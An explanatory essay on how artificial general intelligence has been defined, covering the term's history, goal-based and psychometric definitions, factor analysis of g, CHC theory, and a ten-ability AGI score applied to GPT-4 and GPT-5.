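# How general intelligence is defined for AI systems, and what each definition leaves out

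## What is a definition of general intelligence supposed to do?

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of problem. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, mostly by analyzing test scores statistically, and computer scientists have tried to build it since the 1950s. An AI system that has it is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People agree on little beyond this. Some definitions are based on success at goals, others on accurate prediction, quick learning or the ability to do paid work, and a system can meet one definition but not another. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it, Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

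### Where the term came from

AI researchers pursued general intelligence before they called it that. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and his colleagues proposed a program called the General Problem Solver. They hoped to build one system that could handle a range of problems and to develop a theory of problem solving. The project failed, but according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), it helped to establish general intelligence as a goal of the field.

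Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" (quoted in METR's briefing *AGI*). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, did not know of the article when he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a book title a few years later. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that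 Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001.

Goertzel liked that the term recalled the g factor, the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the variation between people across varied mental tests. He was less happy with the word "general", since every real system will be better at some problems than at others. The book's own definition had little to do with g. It required some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when its makers built it. This emphasis on learning differs from Gubrud's criterion, which is whether a system could staff a factory or an army, so the term had two meanings before most people had heard of it.

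### Seventy definitions of intelligence

The word "intelligence" had no settled definition either. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The most famous is the psychologist Edwin Boring's, that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems, and Roger Schank defined it as getting better over time.

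Legg and Hutter thought the variety was partly superficial. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. (An agent is a system that receives observations from its environment and chooses actions that affect it.) They combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had also turned that sentence into a formula, which they named universal intelligence.

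Legg and Hutter's definition fits the definitions they collected from AI researchers better than those from psychologists. Most of the AI definitions mention goals or success. But V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge one has, and R. W. Young defined it as the faculty of perceiving order in a situation that had seemed disordered. Neither mentioned a goal. Legg and Hutter answer that their definition implicitly includes understanding and learning, because an agent needs both to succeed in many environments. This answer works for a system that acts, but less obviously for one that understands a great deal and does nothing with it. They concede that it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively the correct one.

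### Level and generality

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: what intelligence is, what makes it general, and how much of it counts as human-level. Answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, someone who defines intelligence as skill at prediction still has to say how many subjects the predictions must cover, and whether they must be as good as a professional's or only as good as an ordinary person's.

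A system's performance and its generality can vary independently. Musser observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that proposed "Levels of AGI", puts the two properties in a table. The rows show performance, which is how a system compares with people on a given task, and the columns show generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard. Morris and colleagues place calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", even though its arithmetic is better than anyone's. They had evidently decided what counts as intelligence before measuring how much of it a system has, which is sensible, but the table contains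 no rule for that decision. It also has only two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees too, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their alternative, which has five steps based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) measures capability and generality separately by plotting an agent's success rate against the difficulty of the problems. If ψ(h) is the share of problems of difficulty h that the agent solves, its capability is the area under the curve from h = 0 upward, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh. Its generality depends on the shape of the curve. Generality is highest when the curve is a single step down, meaning that the agent solves every problem up to some difficulty and none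 beyond it. An agent that fails some easy problems and solves some hard ones has a spread-out curve and low generality.

Their worked example shows why difficulty matters. Two agents each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly, across six tasks of four questions each. The first gets at least one question right in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. The first therefore has a much lower variance in task scores (0.016 against 0.203), which suggests it is more general. The new measure rates the second as more general because it is reliable on the easy tasks and the two it fails are difficult, whereas the first makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject wrong.

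By this measure, one human subject was more general but less capable than a computer program on letter-series puzzles. On a different test, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. "General" here means even performance over whatever problems the tester supplied, so a chess engine could come out as highly general on a test made only of chess problems. The results also depend on how the tester grades difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge. Still, they show that a single score for "general intelligence" mixes two quantities, capability and generality, that don't always rise together.

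Setting the threshold at human level is a separate choice, and one Goertzel considers arbitrary. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" hides at least three decisions about which humans, which tasks, and what conditions to use. The choice of humans alone can change whether a system meets the definition. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the skill in question, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A program that translates passably from Finnish into Korean would beat nearly everyone in that sample, but might fall below the median of people who know both languages. People remain the standard of comparison because human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. The field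 therefore works from "a sample of one", in the words of *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), which makes it hard to tell which human traits any general intelligence would need and which are particular to humans.

### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Even if no definition is the correct one, some can be more useful than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose in some theory. He called this procedure explication and set it out most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

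Carnap's stock example is "fish". The everyday concept once included whales, and it suits fishmongers perfectly well, as Brun (2015) remarks in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*. Zoologists adopted a different concept that excludes whales, which Carnap labels *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". They did so because it was more useful for stating what the animals it covers have in common, not because anyone had discovered that the fishmongers were wrong about what "fish" meant.

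Explication has two steps. You begin by saying, informally and with examples, which use of the old word you are after. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, wanted "true" as in "true sentence" and not as in "true friend". Then you give explicit rules for the new concept. Carnap judged the result by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

- Similarity to ordinary use: people can employ the new concept in most cases where they employed the old one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. However well such a definition did otherwise, it would fail here.
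- Exactness: the rules for using the concept are explicit and connect it to other scientific concepts. Chen faults a dictionary that defines intelligence through "understand" and "learn well", since the first is as unclear as "intelligence" and people can take the second in several ways.
- Fruitfulness: the concept lets researchers state many laws or generalisations. This is what justified throwing out the whales.
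- Simplicity: this counts only between candidates that already do well on the rest.

The criteria can conflict. An exact and fruitful definition of general intelligence may well exclude something that everyone used to call intelligent, or include something that nobody did, and Carnap would not have counted either as a refutation.

Peter Strawson objected that to replace an everyday concept with an exact one is "to change the subject", because someone puzzled about a philosophical question gets an answer to a different one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap replied that the original puzzle often came from the vagueness of ordinary language. Both arguments have merit when applied to AGI. Strawson's worry applies whenever a company shows that its model meets an exact definition and the public takes this as a claim about the everyday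 idea.

Rival definitions may also describe different things, as Carnap found with probability. Scholars had long attacked each other's definitions of the word, and he concluded that they had been defining two things: how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. No wider concept covered both. Aguilera Briones thinks the same is true of AGI, and that three of the best-known recent definitions describe three different quantities. He checked the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under psychometric definitions or those based on learning new skills, and it was inconclusive under economic ones. He did all the scoring himself, so the exercise is more an illustration than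 a measurement. Chen also recounts the history of probability but hopes for a single definition, arguing that "more intelligent" ought to mean the same thing whether we compare two people or a person and a program. Whether that is possible depends on whether the rival definitions describe the same thing.

### Four cases

It helps to try every definition on the same four examples: a chess engine, a weather-forecasting model, an educated adult, and a language-model agent of late 2026. These examples also introduce the remaining terms.

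The chess engine is an agent in a very small environment, which consists of a board and an opponent. It observes the position and chooses a move. At the end of the game, the environment gives it a reward, a number that measures how well it did at its assigned goal (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss). The engine also has a world model, an internal representation of how its world works that it can use to predict what will happen. Here, the world model is the rules of chess.

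The weather model takes in measurements of the atmosphere and gives, say, a 70% chance of rain in Lisbon tomorrow, but it makes no choices. This is outcome prediction, which means stating in advance, with probabilities, what someone will observe. Anyone with a rain gauge can score the forecasts over many days without looking inside the program. This also means that good scores alone don't show whether the program contains a world model or has only memorised which conditions tend to come before rain.

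The educated adult plays mediocre chess and can predict rain only by looking out of the window, but can also cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen, calm a frightened child and learn a new job. The language-model agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that supplies it with tools and memory and feeds results back to it. The harness lets the model search for information, write and run programs, and carry on with a task over many steps. Burnell and colleagues point out the difficulty that the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

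Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. A benchmark is easy to mistake for a definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, proposed five tasks for a would-be AGI, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is one.

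### Two ways to leave something out

For any definition, we can ask how it ranks the four cases and which of their capacities it leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. Morris and colleagues leave out consciousness because they want to define AGI by what a system can do, not by what goes on inside it. They do not require physical skill, though they grant that it would make a system more general. They also do not require that the system be in use, because laws and social attitudes can keep people from using a capable system. A reader can dispute each of these omissions. Gubrud, whose definition covers industrial and military work, presumably would have disputed the omission of physical skill. Anyone who thinks physical skill should count can add physical tasks to the definition, such as work in a kitchen.

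Other capacities are missing because the definition cannot express them, and adding tasks to a test does not fix that. These omissions are easy to miss because nobody had to give a reason for them. Researchers derive g from how scores vary across a population of people, so it describes that population and not the breadth of any one mind, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress. For AI systems, it is unclear what the population would be. Reward-based definitions have a similar problem with the weather model. Its forecasts may be the best in the world, but it takes no actions and so earns no reward. Its skill does not count unless somebody redescribes forecasting as a game in which the model earns reward.

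## What do psychologists mean by general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at mental rotation, picturing how a shape would look if it were turned around. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold, and they usually call whatever causes it "general intelligence". *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes the pattern as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology, but notes that after a century nobody has settled what causes it.

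### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), was the first to describe the pattern. He tested 24 children from a village school in Berkshire, one at a time in his own house, on how well they could tell apart shades of grey, weights and musical pitches. He then compared the results with estimates of each child's cleverness in school and common sense outside it. At a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, he had examination results in four subjects, a pitch test and a ranking for musical talent. These correlated as follows, where 0 means no tendency to go together and 1 means perfect agreement:

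| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every figure is positive. Spearman also noticed that classics has the highest correlations with the other measures, that French comes next, and that the figures mostly shrink towards the right and the bottom. He concluded that different activities correlate only because they all draw, to varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

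Spearman then drew a stronger conclusion than his data supported. Measurement errors make correlations look smaller than they are, so he adjusted his figures upward. In the village school, this raised the correlation between intelligence and the senses from 0.38 to 1.01, although no true correlation can exceed 1. He averaged it with two other estimates, got 1.00, and declared that what the senses had in common was general intelligence. Similar adjustments gave a correlation with general intelligence of 0.99 for classics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for judging weights. Later researchers have repeatedly confirmed the positive correlations, but they attribute much less to the general factor than he did.

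### How factor analysis finds one factor

Factor analysis is a method for explaining many correlations with a few underlying quantities, or factors. With a single factor g, a person's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

where the loading λᵢ is the correlation between the test and g, and sᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts have nothing to do with g or with one another, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings: rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

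Researchers can observe the correlations but not the loadings, so they have to calculate the loadings from the correlations. Multiplying the first test's two correlations and dividing by the correlation between the other two tests gives the square of the first test's loading: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8.

Three tests are too few to check the idea, because some set of loadings nearly always fits their correlations. A fourth test makes it possible. If its loading is 0.5, it should correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. You can split four tests into two pairs in three ways, and under a single factor, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same result each time (here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 all equal 0.168). Spearman's figures for classics, English, mathematics and music give products of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.40, which are nearly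 equal.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores, meaning the differences between people, that g accounts for. In the example, the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about half. Kovacs and Conway cite similar estimates of 40% and 50% for large and varied sets of real tests. So even among people, g leaves out about half of the variance in test scores.

### From narrow abilities to g

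A single factor, g, does not fully explain the correlations between tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, so they must share something besides g. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with several independent "primary mental abilities". But these abilities also correlated with each other, and psychologists reintroduced g to explain why.

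The usual solution is a hierarchy. Raymond Cattell had distinguished fluid reasoning, which is solving new problems without relying on learned skills, from crystallized knowledge, which is what a person has already learned. John Carroll built on this in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), for which he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data. He found the same three levels again and again, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes them as narrow abilities at the base, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. Psychologists later merged his scheme with the work of Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC:

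- Narrow abilities are specific skills such as knowing word meanings, holding a string of digits in mind or rotating a shape mentally. There are dozens of them.
- Broad abilities are groups of narrow ones. They include fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, working memory, visual processing, auditory processing, retrieval from long-term memory and processing speed.
- g accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities.

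The hierarchy explains why closely related tests correlate more strongly than less closely related ones. Suppose that two verbal tests each have a loading of 0.8 on crystallized knowledge. Their expected correlation is the product of those loadings, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Suppose also that a rotation test has a loading of 0.8 on visual processing, and that crystallized knowledge and visual processing have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on g. A verbal test and the rotation test are connected only through g, so their expected correlation is the product of all four loadings between them, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.36.

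The top level is optional, though. Kovacs and Conway point out that a model in which the broad abilities correlate, with no g above them, usually fits the data equally well. Horn, one of the people the theory is named after, rejected g.

### Definitions in words

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test, and he meant this as a starting point. He called the definition narrow and wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word, since the everyday meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. He also thought that every test measured some special ability, such as arithmetic, along with intelligence, and adding up many tests was supposed to cancel out the special abilities. He compared intelligence to power in physics, and a special ability to a machine that puts the power to use. The US Army had competent surgeons who scored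 poorly on its tests, and Boring took this to mean only that they had acquired their skill relatively late.

Different tests might measure different things, but in practice this matters less for Boring's definition than one might expect. Kovacs and Conway (2019) cite a study in which large and varied sets of tests produced virtually identical general factors. All the sets could still have left out the same ability.

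The best-known definition in words comes from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson organised in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ, social class and race. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. It describes this capability as broader than "book learning" and includes making sense of one's surroundings. Most of the statement's 25 points are about other topics, including heredity, life outcomes and differences between groups.

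Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign the statement as written. Of the 100 who replied in time, 52 signed and 48 declined. Only seven of those who declined said the statement did not represent the mainstream, while 11 said they didn't know enough to judge. Four disputed the concept of general intelligence itself. The replies are decent evidence of what many specialists believed in 1994, but they can't settle whether those specialists were right.

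The definition describes something that a single person, and arguably a machine, could have. Boring's definition describes performance on a set of tests, while g describes a pattern across many people. The statement connects these ideas by asserting that intelligence tests measure the general capability well, but the correlations alone do not establish this.

### What the tests miss

Gottfredson's statement says that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, character or personality, and are not meant to. Several psychologists think the tests leave out part of intelligence itself.

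Keith Stanovich argues in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that the tests leave out rational judgement, which involves weighing evidence fairly and choosing actions that serve one's goals. People can have plenty of mental capacity, he argues, and still fail to use it when a quick, wrong answer comes to mind. In 2008, he and Richard West had reported that many well-known biases, such as favouring one's own side of an argument and refusing to abandon a project because of money already spent, were nearly unrelated to cognitive ability among university students. However, students with higher ability did better on some other reasoning problems. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined many such problems into one long test of rationality, and its scores correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. Defenders of g can fairly call this a large overlap, but it leaves about half the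 variance unshared, and the biases that worry Stanovich may lie mostly in that half.

Robert Sternberg argues that conventional tests measure analytical ability and neglect creative and practical ability. In a 2006 study of American students, he and his colleagues predicted first-year college grades better when they added tests of creative and practical skill to the SAT, the standard admissions test. Critics doubted that the three abilities were separate intelligences. Nathan Brody found that scores on Sternberg's tests of them correlated with one another and with g. Gottfredson objected that the evidence for practical intelligence came from small studies of a few occupations. Both sides could be partly right, since a test can improve predictions without measuring an ability independent of g.

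Howard Gardner proposed more intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. His evidence included people who lose one ability through brain damage but keep the rest, and prodigies who excel in a single field. According to *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI*, a 2026 review, the theory is still disputed because there is little evidence for it. Spearman had already found evidence against a fully separate musical intelligence, since musical talent correlated with classics at 0.63. Yet he noted that the school's best musician was far from the top academically, which is possible with a correlation of that size. Gardner's case is stronger for bodily skill. When Beth Visser and colleagues tested 200 adults on his proposed intelligences in 2006, the bodily tests loaded much less strongly on the general factor than tests of language or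 logic did.

Gottfredson's statement accepts that abilities of this kind matter in many jobs, but classes them as talents and aptitudes that transfer less widely than general intelligence. It notes that some scholars choose to call them other "intelligences", so the disagreement is partly about words. IQ tests still hardly sample the abilities an educated adult uses to cook in a stranger's kitchen or calm a frightened child.

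### Is g a cause or a by-product?

According to g theory, people differ in a single underlying property, which makes their scores on different tests rise and fall together. Spearman suggested that this property was mental energy. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, suggested it was the speed of mental operations. More recent researchers have looked at the condition of the brain's white matter, but Kovacs and Conway report that white matter condition explains only about 10% of the variance in g.

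Factor analysis can't show that such a property exists, because it can extract a general factor from any table of correlations that are all positive. Finding g is therefore another way of describing the positive manifold, which could have other causes.

One alternative is that abilities help each other grow. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), compare minds to lakes. If lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and more plant species, a factor analysis would produce a general "lake factor", but a biologist would look for ways in which the parts of the ecosystem support one another. In the same way, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. Their model, called mutualism, gives the growth of ability xᵢ as

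dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum covers all the other abilities. The first term describes ordinary growth at rate aᵢ towards a limit Kᵢ, which biology might set. The second is the help that xᵢ gets from the others, with Mᵢⱼ measuring how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the rest.

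An example with two abilities shows how this creates a correlation. Suppose their limits vary equally from person to person and are uncorrelated, and each ability helps the other with strength m. Solving the two equations gives final abilities that correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, which is typical for two mental tests, even though the model contains no general factor.

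The evidence for mutualism is mixed. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism explained these changes better than g theory. But *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 younger children three times at yearly intervals and found no reliable effect of one type of ability on the later growth of another. A child's earlier level in the same area was the best predictor. The sample may have been too small to detect weak effects, but the result gives mutualism no support at those ages.

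Another explanation is that different tests use some of the same mental processes. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even if the mind consists of many independent processes, as long as each test draws on a sample of them and the samples overlap. In their process overlap theory, Kovacs and Conway single out executive processes, which keep attention on a task and block distractions. Nearly every test needs some of these, while only verbal tests need verbal processes and only spatial tests need spatial ones. Weak executive processes act as a bottleneck because a person who loses track of a problem gets it wrong whatever it is about.

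The bottleneck would explain why different tests correlate more strongly among people of low ability than among people of high ability, and why people's worst performances predict g better than their best ones. It also fits the finding that recalling digits in reverse order correlates more strongly with g than repeating them in the original order, since reversing them takes more mental control. Kovacs and Conway concede that the executive processes still need a more precise account.

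Brain injuries pose problems for more than one theory. Damage to particular areas can impair spatial ability but not verbal ability, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway cite this as evidence against the idea that people use one general ability for both. Jensen and Hans Eysenck cited similar cases against Thomson, whose theory seemed to imply that damage would cause widespread impairment. Defenders of g can reply that injuries affect the specific abilities lower in the hierarchy, and Jensen also denied that g was a mental process. Correlations can't settle the question, because overlapping processes and a single cause can produce identical ones. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) suggests that all three explanations may play a part.

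If Kovacs and Conway are right, g is an index like socioeconomic status, which summarizes a person's income, education and social standing. Such an index can be useful for prediction, but it doesn't cause the things it summarizes.

### Differences between people

Whatever causes it, g exists only where people differ. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think and would still find some problems too hard, but would not have g. Jensen agreed that researchers could discover a mental process by studying one person, but would have to study many people to discover a factor such as g.

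Patterns across people can also be a poor guide to what happens within one person. Demetriou and colleagues gave 155 young children 30 sessions of attention training. Children who did better than others on one attention task usually did better on the other two, with an average correlation of 0.72. Within a single child, scores on the three tasks rose and fell together less closely, with a correlation of 0.46. This fell to 0.25 after the researchers removed effects such as steady improvement.

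The g factor also does not measure how capable people are as a group. Adding 100 points to everyone's score on every test would leave all the correlations unchanged. For the same reason, an ability that everyone has to the same degree has no effect on g, however important it is. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, can learn to build ships, prove theorems and send probes to other planets. Whatever makes that difference may be something that nearly all humans share.

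Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with flight. Someone trying to build the first flying machine would learn much more by asking how birds stay in the air at all than by looking for a general factor that predicts which pigeons fly faster or turn more tightly. He grants that g is some evidence that general intelligence exists, but he considers the gap between humans and chimpanzees much stronger evidence. Differences within a species might still offer clues if the features that set humans apart also vary a little from person to person. But a general factor is no sign of human-like breadth, since researchers have reported one in mice, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024) reports one in pigeons' performance on mental tasks.

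Neither a single language-model agent nor a single educated adult has a general factor, or g. To apply the psychologists' concept to the agent, researchers have to score it on human abilities, such as those in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, or look for a general factor across many AI models, and they have tried both.

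## Can tests designed for people define general intelligence in a machine?

The simplest way to apply the psychologists' concept to a machine is to give it the kinds of tests they give people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) built a definition on this idea in *A Definition of AGI*. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...", using versatility to mean breadth and proficiency to mean depth.

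### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities of CHC theory into a list of ten and gave each one 10 points, so that a system with 100% is an AGI. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
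| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
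| Speed | React to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples instead of providing a fixed benchmark. Anyone interested can try the task on a model and grade the result by hand. Some tasks also have a pass mark. A model gets both points for science if it earns top marks in two subjects, such as chemistry and biology, on the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take for university credit. On pattern puzzles, it gets nothing if it does worse than the median person, and full marks only if it reaches the 90th percentile. The researchers keep their two sets of these puzzles private so that companies can't train models on them. Hand grading also makes the score harder to game, but two graders may disagree.

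A model that narrowly misses a pass mark can get the same zero as one that cannot attempt the task. GPT-5 got 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning, but a model earns those points only by scoring above 80% on each of five tests, one of which is about reading clock faces. GPT-5 also got 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts, where the pass mark is an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions.

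The published scores stop at GPT-5. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the two models on their website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) reuses their figures. So the language-model agent of late 2026 has no score. The chess engine and the weather model would get roughly zero, since neither can read a question.

The educated adult would not reach 100% either. By definition, nine in ten people fall below the 90th percentile on the pattern puzzles, and few adults remember their multivariable calculus. One point requires generating short videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which nobody can do unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not an ordinary graduate. They report no total for any actual person, so it is hard to judge how far 57%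 is below an educated adult's score.

### The zero for memory

A language model learns during training, when its developers adjust its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights normally stay fixed after that. In a conversation, the model works from its context window, the text it can take in at one time, and that text is lost when the session ends.

The tests of long-term memory storage are designed to expose this. The examiner gives the model material such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number, a voice paired with a name, or a request to always use the Oxford comma. The examiner then starts a new session with external tools switched off, often after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and checks what the model has retained. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned no points on any of these tests.

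People work around the weaknesses in a model's memory. Programmers load a whole codebase into a long context window so that the model needn't remember it, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They argue that long contexts are expensive and will not be enough for work that builds on weeks of experience. A search engine can find public facts, but it can't replace a model's memory of its own dealings with a particular person.

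This assumes that an ability counts only if it belongs to the model itself, which is open to dispute. The harness of a language-model agent can save notes to a file and look them up the following week. With such notes, the agent could give the phone number perfectly and might well remember the comma. It is debatable whether the agent then has a long-term memory. Doctors will still say that a patient has amnesia even if a diary helps them keep every appointment, but nobody thinks an ordinary adult is less competent for using one.

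Examiners have good reason to restrict tools, because an exam's questions are only a small sample of what they want to know about. A student with a phrasebook can pass a vocabulary test and then fail to follow a conversation. But this objection applies only to tools that help on the test and fail elsewhere. A month-long test with notes allowed would show whether an agent's notes are useful on a month-long project. If they are, testing the agent without them measures a system that nobody uses.

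Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may not be separable, and the human brain has specialised parts too. They acknowledge a risk: if a model can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. They say that, at the very least, the people it is compared with should have the same tools.

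Hendrycks and colleagues are not entirely consistent about search. They switch it off when testing common sense and recall of facts, but leave it on for current affairs. That exception is sensible, because a model with fixed weights can't know this week's news, though elsewhere they count the same workaround as a contortion. Their memory score of zero fairly describes GPT-5 without tools, but an agent built around the same model might remember enough to do a job.

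### How to average an uneven profile

The total is an arithmetic mean, so full marks in mathematics can make up for having no memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The geometric mean is much stricter. To calculate it for ten scores, you multiply them together and take the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for something in between. Both means belong to a family with an adjustable exponent p:

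Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are a system's scores on n abilities. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For a system with scores of 100 and 25 on two abilities, the three means are 62.5, 50 and 40. A system with equal scores gets the same result whatever p is. Fourati's coherence score is the average over the whole range:

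coherence = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7% by this measure. Fourati used the first version of the scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

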